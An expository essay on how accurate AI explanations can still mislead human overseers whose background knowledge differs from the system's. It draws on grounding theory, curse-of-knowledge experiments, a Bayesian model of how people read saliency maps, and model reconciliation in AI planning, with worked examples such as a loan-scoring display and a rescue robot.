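# Why AI explanations mislead overseers whose background models differ from the system's

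## What an explanation needs from its reader

Many AI systems that recommend or make decisions also explain them, with a list of the factors that counted, a highlighted image or a few paragraphs of reasoning, for example. People who supervise these systems use the explanations to decide whether to approve an output, correct it or stop relying on the system. For that to work, the explanation has to be true and its reader has to come away with true beliefs. A true explanation can still mislead, because readers interpret it using their own knowledge and expectations, which may differ from those the explanation's designers assumed.

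In an invented example, a bank scores loan applicants with a simple formula, and a loan officer reviews each refusal. One applicant scores 18 points below the average applicant. The officer's screen lists two features that "contributed negatively", on-time payment rate and number of loans, at −9 points each. The officer wants to tell the applicant how to improve and takes "contributed negatively" to mean "too low". That reading gives good advice about the payment rate, since paying more bills on time would raise the score, but bad advice about the number of loans, since another loan would lower the score further.

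Both entries on the screen are correct. The formula compares each feature with its average and multiplies the difference by a weight:

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-time payment rate | 82% | 94% | +0.75 per percentage point | −12 × 0.75 = −9 |
| Number of loans | 5 | 2 | −3 per loan | 3 × −3 = −9 |

A minus sign can come from having too little of something that helps or too much of something that hurts. The officer sees only the last column, which is the same for both features.

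The loan officer is an *overseer*, a person who must judge, approve or correct what an AI system does. A *background model* is the set of facts, concepts and expectations that a person or system brings to an explanation. The officer's background model includes the expectation that a negative entry marks a shortfall, while the bank's system has the weights and the averages. A *faithful explanation* accurately describes what produced the system's output, as the two entries do. The officer's belief about loans is a *misreading*, a false belief that a reader draws from an explanation that does not state or support it.

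A false explanation misdescribes what produced the output, so even a reader who understands it perfectly ends up with a false belief. When a reader misreads an accurate explanation, the false belief comes from something the reader added. The overseer gives a wrong answer in both cases, so telling them apart requires a test designed for that purpose.

Communication engineering has a similar distinction. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures how accurately a receiver can recover the symbols a sender transmitted. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) points out that two people can receive the same signal without error and still assign different meanings to it, because the theory assumes fixed decoding rules that both ends know. The loan officer received "−9" twice without error and decoded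 it with the wrong rule. Abbaschian's main concern is undetected misunderstanding, in which neither party notices that they mean different things. The loan officer's misunderstanding goes undetected because half of the advice is sound and nothing on the screen looks odd.

### Kinds of explanation

The two-line display is one of several common formats. Applied to the same applicant where possible, they are:

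- Local feature importance gives each input a number for its contribution to one particular decision. The bank's display is an example.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output: with three loans instead of five, this applicant would have scored 6 points higher.
- A response curve for one case, which statisticians call an individual conditional expectation or ICE curve, plots how the output for this applicant would move if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. The curve for payment rate would slope upward and the curve for loans downward.
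- A saliency map colours the parts of an image, or the words of a text, that most affected the output.
- Concept examples are sets of cases that share some property the system uses. The reader has to work out the property from the cases.
- Reasoning text is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer.

Either the counterfactual or the pair of curves would have given the loan officer the direction that the list of contributions left out. Both suit the question of what the applicant should change, but someone auditing why the bank refused this applicant might reasonably prefer the list. What a reader needs depends on what they already know and what they are trying to do, and research on ordinary conversation describes in some detail how people adjust what they say to both.

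### Common ground and grounding

*Common ground* is what two parties know and know that they share. People tell each other things in order to add to it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that uttering the right words is not enough to do this. In a recorded exchange they use as an example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara doesn't catch the end and says "have a car?", Alan says yes, and Barbara answers that they don't. Alan's first turn was a complete question, but on Clark and Brennan's account he had not succeeded in asking it until Barbara's answer gave him reason to think she had understood.

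This process is called *grounding*, the exchange of evidence by which two parties establish that something was understood well enough for their purpose. It has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance to the partner. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker registers that evidence. The acceptance phase can take several turns, as it did for Alan, and may contain smaller presentations and acceptances.

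A repair usually starts when the partner senses that something is missing. Clark and Brennan list four states that partners may believe themselves to be in: they didn't notice the utterance, noticed it without hearing it properly, heard it without understanding it, or understood it. Barbara asked because she knew she had missed the last phrase, but the loan officer believes the display is perfectly clear and has no reason to ask. Listeners who misread an utterance think they have understood it, so a speaker can't rely on them to report the mistake.

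Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, make a related criticism of theories in which an utterance joins the common ground unless somebody objects. In one invented example, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may think that Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. He has no reason to object, and from then on his and Ann's beliefs about what they share diverge. Clark and Schaefer conclude that people look for positive evidence of understanding as well as for signs of trouble.

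Clark and Brennan describe three especially common forms of positive evidence of understanding. The most basic is continued attention, since a listener who looks away or looks puzzled has probably stopped following. Acknowledgments such as "uh huh" or a nod are stronger evidence, but they show only that listeners *think* they have understood. The most informative is a relevant next turn, because its content can reveal a misunderstanding. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a man asks how much Norman "gets off", meaning time off work, and is told "only Friday and Monday". Clark and Schaefer note that a reply of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have exposed a misunderstanding at once.

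People don't ground everything to the same standard. Clark and Brennan count something as grounded when both parties believe the listener has understood it "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and the techniques people choose vary with the purpose. When callers to British directory enquiries needed an exact telephone number, they repeated it back to the operator more than 70% of the time. An expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump named a part, waited for "okay", and only then explained where the part went. Two people in the same conversation can also hold different standards, as when a father keeps checking whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction long after the child is satisfied.

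This matters for overseers because they use the same display for different purposes. The loan officer understands the two entries well enough to say which features counted against this applicant, but not what the applicant should change. An officer who has used the display for months to answer the first question may reasonably feel competent with it, and the misreading will do harm only when the second question comes up.

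### What a one-way explanation lacks

How people ground also depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan propose that people try to minimise the *joint* effort of speaker and listener, and that a medium changes how much effort each technique takes. They describe eight properties a medium may have:

- the parties share a physical setting
- they can see each other
- they can hear each other
- messages arrive roughly as the sender produces them
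- both can send at once
- turns stay in order
- the receiver can reread a message
- the sender can revise a message before sending it

Face-to-face conversation has the first six. Letters and email have only the last two.

Clark and Brennan left one-way media such as books and newspapers out of their comparison, but their scheme extends easily to a written AI explanation. As with a letter, the overseer can reread the explanation, and its designers could revise it as often as they liked before anyone saw it. Unlike a letter, it doesn't come with an expectation of a reply, so the presentation phase takes place but the acceptance phase doesn't. None of the three forms of evidence reaches the designers. They don't see the officer frown at the screen or hear the advice the officer gives the applicant. That advice is the kind of next turn that would reveal the problem, but the applicant who hears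 it can't spot the error.

Many systems collect one response from the overseer, a click on "approve" or "reject". Like an "uh huh" in conversation, the click is weak evidence that the overseer understood the explanation, because an officer would confirm this refusal whether they had understood the second entry or misread it.

The medium also shifts effort from one stage of communication to another. Clark and Brennan distinguish eleven "costs of grounding", including those of formulating an utterance, delay, faults and repair. In conversation a long pause is awkward and a repair is easy, so people speak quickly and fix problems as they go. A letter writer can pause without awkwardness, but a repair that the reader has to start takes much more effort, so sensible writers put more work into formulation. The designers of an AI explanation are in the same position, except that a repair may never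 start.

Conversation with the system restores some of these resources, since the overseer can ask questions and the system can respond, but the overseer may not use them fully. In human conversation someone initiates a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, according to research that Abbaschian cites, and people are less likely to do so when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. Abbaschian infers that misunderstandings arise about as often as ever and that people now catch fewer of them. The argument is plausible, but the studies behind it measured how people behave in particular media, not whether the share of misunderstandings they catch has fallen over time.

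### Audience design and the curse of knowledge

Without an acceptance phase, nearly everything depends on getting the presentation right for the reader. *Audience design* means shaping what one says to fit what one believes the listener knows. People do it constantly, for instance by saying "my sister" to a stranger and "Ruth" to a cousin. For the bank, it might mean adding "each further loan lowers the score" to the second line of the display. Designers would see a need for this addition only if they expected officers to read "negative" as "too low".

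Speakers often know they are unsure of their audience, and in conversation they can check whether they are understood. Clark and Brennan describe a speaker who, trying to identify an abstract figure for a partner, calls it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with a rising tone that invites the partner to confirm the description or offer a better one. Designers of a written display can't check this way, so they have to predict what the reader knows, and such predictions err in a consistent direction.

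The *curse of knowledge* is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much others know or will understand. Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* (2021) describes its best-known demonstration, an experiment by Elizabeth Newton, then a graduate student at Stanford University. Newton asked people to choose a well-known song and tap its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would succeed half of the time, but the listeners named only 3 of 120 songs. They heard the taps without the tune that the tappers were hearing in their heads.

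Much of that gap comes from the task, since tapping removes the melody and leaves the listener with very little to go on. Readers of a written explanation probably won't miss 97% of what it conveys. But people make the same kind of error in more ordinary communication. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments in which people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate by email, where readers cannot hear intonation or see gestures. Two of the experiments traced this overconfidence to writers' difficulty in detaching from their own perspective. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) had participants study trivia questions and then estimate what percentage of novices would know the answers. They describe people's own knowledge as consistently contaminating such estimates.

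Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether the bias disappears when people stand to lose money from it. They first asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports by an investment service. Two months later they showed the same reports, with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, to a second group, who had to work out what the first group had predicted. The second group traded assets that paid a dividend equal to the first group's average prediction, so traders who let the actual earnings influence them would misprice the assets.

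Write $X$ for a company's earnings, $I_0$ for what the first group knew and $I_1$ for the same information plus the actual result. A perfectly rational trader who knows $I_1$ would set the extra knowledge aside and estimate the first group's forecast as $E(X \mid I_0)$. Camerer and colleagues modelled what people actually do as a mixture:

$$E[E(X \mid I_0) \mid I_1] = w\,E(X \mid I_1) + (1 - w)\,E(X \mid I_0)$$

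The weight $w$ measures the curse. At $w = 0$ the trader ignores the private information, and at $w = 1$ assumes that everyone else has it too. If the first group predicted earnings of 3 dollars a share and the company earned 4, a trader with $w = 0.5$ would guess that the first group had predicted 3.50.

Market prices settled between the two extremes. For comparison, Camerer and colleagues gave the same estimation task to students working alone and paid them a dollar for each accurate answer. Nineteen received no feedback and thirteen learned the correct answer after every guess, but the feedback made no detectable difference. The students in the markets showed about half as much bias as those working alone.

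The feedback condition counts against the idea that the market worked by giving people feedback. Camerer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the less biased traders, who seemed to know roughly who they were and who made bids, offers and trades somewhat more often than the others, though they found this effect to be small. The halving is also a rough figure, because the difference was statistically significant for three of the eight companies and the traders and the solitary students came from different universities. With only thirteen people making eight guesses each, the feedback condition also can't rule out that longer practice would help.

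Camerer and colleagues suggest how the curse of knowledge might operate for one of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, whose earnings rose from $3.37 a share in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. That remark looks like an obvious clue to someone who knows the 1980 result, but like one detail among many to someone who doesn't. Knowing the result changes which evidence stands out, and a person can't easily choose to see the evidence as they did before.

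The engineers who build a display like the bank's face the same difficulty. They know the weights, so to them one entry obviously means "pays late too often" and the other "owes on too many loans". Camerer and colleagues also asked 31 students who did not know the actual earnings to guess the first group's predictions, and these guesses showed no systematic bias. People who lacked the extra knowledge were better judges of what others without it would think. The bank would therefore probably learn more by showing the two entries to a few loan officers who have never seen the formula, and asking what the applicant should change, than by asking its engineers to imagine how a loan officer would read them. Experiments on people can't settle whether a language model that writes its own explanations misjudges its readers in a similar way.

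## Predicting how an overseer will interpret an explanation

Designers can test an explanation on people who don't know the system to see whether they misread it, but they can't test every explanation the system will produce, so it would help to predict which ones people will misread. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a theory that makes such predictions for saliency maps. According to the theory, people interpret an explanation by comparing it with the explanations they would have given themselves. They therefore match a true explanation to the wrong answer when it looks more like what they would have given for that answer than for the right one.

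### Projection and comparison

Under this theory, people start by expecting the AI to decide as they would. Yang and colleagues base this on evidence that people assume others are like themselves until they learn otherwise, and that they treat computers much as they treat people. Someone who sees a dog in a photo expects an image classifier to answer "dog". How far the explanation then shifts that expectation depends on how closely it resembles the explanation that person would give for each possible answer.

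Suppose that a classifier has labelled a photo $x$, and that a person who sees the photo and a saliency map $e$ has to work out which label it chose. Yang and colleagues model the person's belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

- $P(c \mid x)$ is the *prior*, the person's belief that the AI chose label $c$ before they see the map.
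- $p(e \mid c, x)$ is the *likelihood*, how likely the person would be to offer map $e$ as an explanation for label $c$.
- $P(c \mid e, x)$ is the *posterior*, the person's belief that the AI chose $c$ after they see the map.
- The sum runs over every label $c'$ that the person is considering, so that the beliefs add up to 1.

The likelihood falls exponentially as the map departs from the one the person would have drawn:

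$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp[-\lambda(1 - s_c)], \qquad s_c = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,h_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

Here $h$ is the map that the person would draw to explain label $c$, and $e_i$ and $h_i$ are the values of the two maps at pixel $i$. The similarity $s_c$ is 0 for maps that don't overlap and 1 for maps with the same pattern. The rate parameter $\lambda > 0$ sets how fast the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to treat a new thing like a familiar one falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

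With only two possible labels, $a$ and $b$, the $\lambda$ in front cancels out and the rule becomes a statement about odds:

$$\frac{P(a \mid e, x)}{P(b \mid e, x)} = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} \times \exp[\lambda(s_a - s_b)]$$

So only the difference between the two similarities affects the reader's belief. A map that resembles both of the reader's own explanations equally does not change that belief, however accurate the map is.

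Suppose $\lambda = 3$ and the AI labels a photo of a dog lying next to a ball as "ball". A reader who expects "dog" gives "ball" a prior of 0.3. The map highlights the ball, so its similarity to the reader's own map is 0.8 for "ball" and 0.2 for "dog". The odds on "ball" rise from 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 to 0.43 × exp(3 × 0.6) ≈ 2.6, a probability of about 0.72, so the explanation has corrected the reader's wrong expectation.

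Now suppose the dog is holding the ball in its mouth and the AI has labelled the photo "dog" because of the muzzle. The reader initially thinks "dog" and "ball" are equally likely. The map highlights a patch around the mouth. The reader would have explained "dog" by circling the whole animal, which contains the patch and has four times its area, so the similarity is √(1/4) = 0.5. They would have explained "ball" by circling the ball, which fills 64% of the patch, so the similarity is √0.64 = 0.8. The odds on "ball" rise from 1 to exp(3 × 0.3) ≈ 2.5, a probability of about 0.71. The map is accurate, since the AI did rely on the muzzle, but it misleads a reader who would have explained "dog" differently.

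An explanation can also point in the right direction but too weakly to overcome the reader's prior. In the first photo, the similarity for "ball" has to exceed the similarity for "dog" by about 0.28 before the reader thinks "ball" is the more likely label.

### How well the theory predicts readers

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photos labelled by ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that had mislabelled 59 of them. For each photo, participants chose which of two labels they thought the AI had given. One was the true label, and the other was either the AI's mistake or, where the AI was right, a label it tended to confuse with the true one. Forty-one participants saw only the photos, and their answers were used as the prior. Another 46 also saw saliency maps.

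In a separate task, people drew their own explanations on blurred copies of the photos. One group of 65 circled whatever the true label named, and another group of 72 circled the regions they thought the AI had attended to when it chose the other label. Yang and colleagues averaged the drawings for each label and compared the averages with the AI's map, which left $\lambda$ as the only number to fit. The two groups had slightly different instructions, so the drawings for the true label may show where the object was more than how people would explain the label.

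The share of participants who correctly identified the AI's label was:

| | Photo only | Photo and map |
|---|---|---|
| AI mislabelled the photo | 33% | 47% |
| AI labelled it correctly | 86% | 83% |

Without a map, participants expected the AI to give the true label 73% of the time, but it had done so for only 34% of the photos. The maps helped them notice the AI's mistakes but didn't help when the AI was right. Yang and colleagues had expected this, because a classifier sometimes reaches the right label using parts of the photo that a person would ignore.

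The theory's predictions of how many participants would identify the AI's label on each photo had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the real figures. Part of that must come from the prior, which Yang and colleagues measured on the same photos. Better evidence that people compare explanations comes from three reduced models, all of which predicted the answers significantly less well than the full one:

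- The first kept only the prior and ignored the map.
- The second compared the maps by adding up their differences pixel by pixel, instead of measuring how far the important regions overlapped. It lost the least accuracy.
- The third used a likelihood curve that gives a similarity of 0.2 the same weight as a similarity of 0.8. It did about as badly as ignoring the map altogether, as one would expect if closer resemblance always strengthens a reader's belief.

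On 33 of the 89 photos, participants did worse with the map than without it, and the theory accounted for these cases too. But the maps were estimates of what the classifier had relied on, and Yang and colleagues describe some as poor, so not all of these cases are misreadings of accurate explanations.

The 73% figure doesn't show whether people expect the true label because they project their own answer onto the AI or because they believe image classifiers are usually right. Telling these apart requires questions without a right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices, such as how much to gamble or give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, would choose on average when acting for a human user, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

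In all nine problems, participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choice. When offered 100 tokens to share, for example, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In eight of the nine problems, predictions also rose with participants' own choices, by about 0.35 to 0.5 units for each extra unit they chose. A belief that AI is usually right can't explain that pattern, because all the participants were predicting the same model.

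Participants who had used AI more did not project less or predict more accurately. He and colleagues later asked 300 other people to predict human choices. They projected about as much but predicted more accurately, probably because people resemble one another more than they resemble GPT-4o. Newer models may come closer to what people expect on average, but He and colleagues think individuals will keep projecting their own preferences.

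People also expect an AI's abilities to go together the way a person's do. In an example from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), a language model computed an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. An overseer who saw only the first answer would reasonably have trusted the second, because a person who can do the harder task can nearly always do the easier one.

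### What the theory leaves out

The formula's largest omissions are language and dialogue. Two saliency maps of the same photo can be compared by how much they overlap, but there is no similarly natural measure for two sentences. The formula also leaves out the conclusions listeners draw from a speaker's choice to mention one thing and not another, and their ability to ask what the speaker meant. Yang and colleagues suggest that psychological research on similarity could extend their approach to text and tables. The loan officer's mistake fits their approach, since the officer would have written "contributed negatively" about a feature that was too low. But this is an analogy, and they tested only saliency maps.

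The theory also describes an average reader. Yang and colleagues averaged both the priors and the drawings across people, so their model can't predict how two overseers with different training would read the same map. It also needs human drawings for every new image, so it saves less testing than a designer might hope.

In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady discuss what changes when the AI system works with language. People understand text so easily that they rarely notice how they do it, and they fill gaps in an explanation of a language model from their own understanding of language. For instance, a reader who sees a highlighted word may assume that its meaning mattered, even though the model relied on its position or on the words that usually accompany it.

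According to Sevastjanova and El-Assady, readers given an accurate and complete explanation understand the model if the explanation fits what they already believe or if they are willing to change their minds. Otherwise they invent a reason that preserves their existing view. If the explanation is inaccurate, readers who accept it form a false belief, while sceptical readers avoid the error but learn nothing.

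The paper argues a position and reports no experiment of its own, and part of its argument rests on the disputed claim that language models learn the form of language without its meaning. But its point about readers requires only that the model and its readers use different cues.

### Inferring more than the explanation contains

Comparison can explain why a reader picks the wrong answer from a set of candidates, but readers also use explanations to answer questions the explanations don't address. The *scope of an explanation* is the set of questions it can correctly answer. For example, the bank's display didn't show which way the applicant should change each feature, so that question was outside its scope.

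*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people do this. The study showed 200 online participants in the UK explanations of a model that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements. For half of the participants, the model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like the bank's into a probability, and for the rest it was a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no tests. Both models are simple enough to explain exactly, so wrong answers couldn't come from an unfaithful explanation.

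Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation settled one of the statements but gave no basis for judging the other. These were some of the statements outside the explanations' scope:

| Explanation | What it showed | Statement outside its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each measurement overall | Raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk |
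| Decision surface | How one person's prediction varies with two measurements while the rest stay fixed | Those two measurements influenced this person's result most |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change to two measurements that would reverse the prediction | Those two measurements influenced this person's result most |
| Model architecture (decision tree) | The complete tree | Blood pressure influenced this person's result most |

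Participants did best on the out-of-scope statement for counterfactuals, but only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer", compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three options. Scores were significantly lower for the other three formats. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of the eight statements, though it was the right answer to four. Even if all those choices were correct, they recognised only about 47% of the out-of-scope statements.

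The error in the first row of the table is similar to the loan officer's mistake. The length of a measurement's bar in a feature importance chart doesn't show the direction of its effect, but many participants inferred one. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the errors in the second and third rows come from confirmation bias, in which people assume that a feature that affects the prediction must be the most important one. Participants may also have interpreted the explanation as they would ordinary conversation. When a doctor mentions only glucose and BMI, patients can usually assume that these matter most. But Xuan and colleagues had picked the two measurements for the decision surface at random from those the model used.

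Readers can also take a counterfactual as a claim about what would make the person healthier, when it describes only the model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calls explanations "leaky" if they invite such out-of-scope readings.

Xuan and colleagues found that participants judged the in-scope statements more accurately for feature importance and decision surfaces than for counterfactuals and model architecture. Participants also rated the first two formats easier to understand, but misread them more often. People who misread a feature importance chart were more confident in their answer than those who recognised its limits.

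A confusing explanation may simply make people click "cannot infer", which is the correct answer for half of the statements. Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident participants chose this option only slightly more often than average, 1.95 times against 1.88. This is evidence against that possibility but doesn't rule it out, because it compares people, while the pattern is a difference between formats. Some of that difference may also come from how hard the statements were, since there were only four formats and each had different statements.

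Participants who understood an explanation's content, and so did well on the in-scope statements, did no better than others on the statements the explanation couldn't settle. Participants with more education scored slightly better on both kinds of statement. A background in science or engineering helped with the in-scope statements but had no detectable effect on whether people noticed that an explanation couldn't answer the question.

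### Readers with and without AI training

Training in AI might seem more likely to help, since it teaches people what the numbers in an explanation mean. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online participants who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them:

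- One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- Another only announced each action, for example "I will stand still".
- The third displayed five numbers without labels. These were its *Q-values*, the robot's estimates of how much future reward each available action would bring.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed, and explained their rankings in writing. Both groups tended to give the top rank to the robot that explained its reasons. Its high ranking doesn't make those explanations accurate, because a translation network produced them to sound like what a person making the same moves might say.

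The groups differed over the other two robots. The AI students had about twice the odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that displayed numbers, while the people without AI training had about twice the odds of giving one to the robot that made plain announcements. The students found the numbers less understandable than the announcements but considered the robot that displayed them more intelligent.

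Their written answers suggest why. Many students took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, though all three robots used the same one, and they expected to be able to use the numbers to debug it. One student wrote that this robot "clearly had an algorithm that worked" but admitted not knowing what it would do next. A few students worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the highest. Even they couldn't have learned from the numbers why the robot valued one action over another, because a Q-value doesn't record the reason.

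Some participants without AI training were impressed by the numbers for the opposite reason. One wrote that they "deemed it to be intelligent" because the output was incomprehensible. This group also used the plain announcements in a way that Ehsan and colleagues hadn't intended. When a robot said that it would move right and then did so, they took the match as a sign that it was working properly, even though a robot can announce a bad move as reliably as a good one.

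Ehsan and colleagues recorded preferences and impressions, so the experiment doesn't show how many people in each group would have made a wrong decision about a robot. One group came from a single university course and the other from an online labour market, so they may have differed in more than their knowledge of AI. Few designers would display five numbers without labels, but people can interpret a labelled number differently too. In earlier fieldwork that Ehsan and colleagues cite, business analysts took an AI system's accuracy score as a measure of its overall quality, while data scientists took it as information about the types of error the system made.

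### Conditions that predict a misreading

A designer can check for several of these conditions before anyone sees the explanation. A misreading is more likely when:

- The explanation resembles what the reader would say in support of a different answer. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, this comparison helped to predict which maps would mislead people.
- The system's choices differ from the ones the reader would make. The participants of He and colleagues expected GPT-4o to choose much as they did, and experience with AI didn't correct this.
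- The explanation shows only some of the features and doesn't say how they were selected. Xuan and colleagues found that people took the features on display to be the most important ones.
- The format is easy to understand, but the reader's question lies outside its scope. Feature importance charts and decision surfaces had this problem in the same study.
- The explanation contains numbers whose meaning the reader has to guess. Both of the groups that Ehsan and colleagues studied saw intelligence in unlabelled Q-values.
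- The reader's training suggests a use that the explanation can't serve, as when the AI students expected to debug a robot from its Q-values.

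## Finding where the overseer's model differs from the system's

One way to decide what an explanation should say is to compare what the overseer believes about the system with the model the system actually uses, then explain the differences that make the system's decision look wrong. This approach, called *model reconciliation*, comes from AI planning, the study of programs that find a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Earlier planning programs justified a plan entirely in terms of their own model, as if the listener shared it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) called such explanations soliloquies and proposed model reconciliation as the alternative.

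### Choosing which differences to tell

Suppose a robot has to reach a room in an earthquake-damaged building while a commander oversees it from outside. Route A takes 6 minutes, route B takes 10 and route C takes 8. The commander's map, drawn before the earthquake, shows A and B as clear and C as blocked by a wall. The robot has found that rubble now blocks A and B and that the wall across C has collapsed. It takes C, so to the commander it appears to be heading for a wall.

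A planning model contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including each action's requirements, effects and cost. The robot's model is $M^R$. The commander's model of the robot, $M^H$, is what the commander believes the robot's situation, goal and abilities to be. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) that $M^H$ can't simply be inferred from how the commander would act. Someone who would climb over rubble may not expect a wheeled robot to do the same.

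The cost $C(\pi, M)$ of a plan $\pi$ in a model $M$ is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan would fail in $M$. $C^*_M$ is the lowest cost of any plan that works in $M$. The robot's plan is the best one in the robot's own model, where the plan's cost and $C^*_M$ are both 8. In the commander's model, the robot's plan has infinite cost, while the best plan costs 6.

An explanation is a set $E$ of corrections to the commander's model, all of which agree with the robot's model. It is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the commander's updated model:

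$$C(\pi, M^H + E) = C^*_{M^H + E}$$

Once the commander accepts a complete explanation, no alternative looks cheaper than what the robot did. Chakraborti and colleagues define four types of explanation, not all of them complete:

- A *full model patch* gives every difference between the two models.
- A *plan patch* gives only the differences that concern actions in the plan.
- A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the updated model.
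- A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set that does this and continues to do so whatever other true differences the person learns later.

For the rescue robot, they work out as follows:

| Explanation | What the robot tells the commander | Routes on the updated map | How the choice of C looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A 6, B 10 | Impossible |
| Plan patch | C is clear | A 6, C 8, B 10 | Worse than A |
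| Minimally complete | C is clear, A is blocked | C 8, B 10 | Best |
| Full model patch | C is clear, A and B are blocked | C 8 | The only option |

The plan patch is true and is about the route the robot took, but the commander still thinks the robot chose badly. The missing fact is about a route the robot didn't take. To find it, a program starts from the commander's map and tries sets of corrections, smallest first. No single correction is enough. Among the pairs, "C is clear" and "B is blocked" still leaves A looking better, and "A is blocked" and "B is blocked" leaves no route. Only "C is clear" and "A is blocked" works. When the maps differ in many ways, this search takes a lot of computation, because checking each set means solving a planning problem.

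The rescue example doesn't show how the last two types differ, since learning that B is blocked can't make C look worse. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the difference with Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so one action meets both requirements. A user who knows none of this thinks that tucking the arm is a wasted step. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because it seems to lack a step that lowers the torso. The minimally monotonic explanation avoids this by instead telling the user that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

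A minimal explanation also leaves some false beliefs uncorrected. The commander still thinks B is clear, which doesn't matter for judging this plan but could matter a great deal for sending in a second team. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that such explanations could count as lies by omission, since they may rely on the person's false beliefs to stay short.

When even the shortest explanation is long, the robot can deliver it in parts while it works. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) tested this with people watching a simulated rover, who found it less mentally demanding than hearing everything at the start. To count as an explanation in their paper, a set of corrections only has to narrow the gap between the cost of the robot's plan and the cost of the best plan the person can see. By that standard, even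 "C is clear" counts as an explanation, because it narrows the gap from infinity to 2 minutes.

This framework can also describe explanations outside planning. LIME, a widely used method for estimating local feature importance, gives the reader a simple formula that approximates the system's behaviour near one case. Sreedharan and colleagues describe LIME as model reconciliation that assumes the reader's model is empty. The loan officer's misreading shows how that assumption can fail.

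### How people explain plans and judge them

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, tested whether people explain plans this way themselves, using a mock search-and-rescue task. In the first of two experiments, 22 students played the robot. Each saw 12 plans on an accurate map, next to a teammate's faulty map, and marked whatever corrections would convince the teammate that the plan would work and was the best available.

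The 12 students who received only these instructions mostly gave full patches. Another 10 were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people could find the smallest sufficient set of corrections, but didn't usually look for it unless asked to be brief. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so it was easy to list every difference. Most students thought map corrections were necessary, but they were less sure that corrections were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives.

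In the second experiment, 27 other participants played the commander. They saw the robot's plan on a map that might be out of date and decided whether it was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanation was a full patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation, chosen at random. Participants who asked for one overwhelmingly gave the answer that the corrected map supported, and most said their trust in the robot had grown.

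This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because the correct answer after a full patch or a minimally complete explanation was always "optimal". Someone who assumed that a robot with an explanation must have chosen well would have scored just as highly. The plan patches are a better test. On a few maps they showed only that the plan would work, and participants answered accordingly. Chakraborti and colleagues scored this as correct, although the robot's plan was the best available. These participants reasoned well from true information to a false belief about the robot, as the commander does when told only that C is clear.

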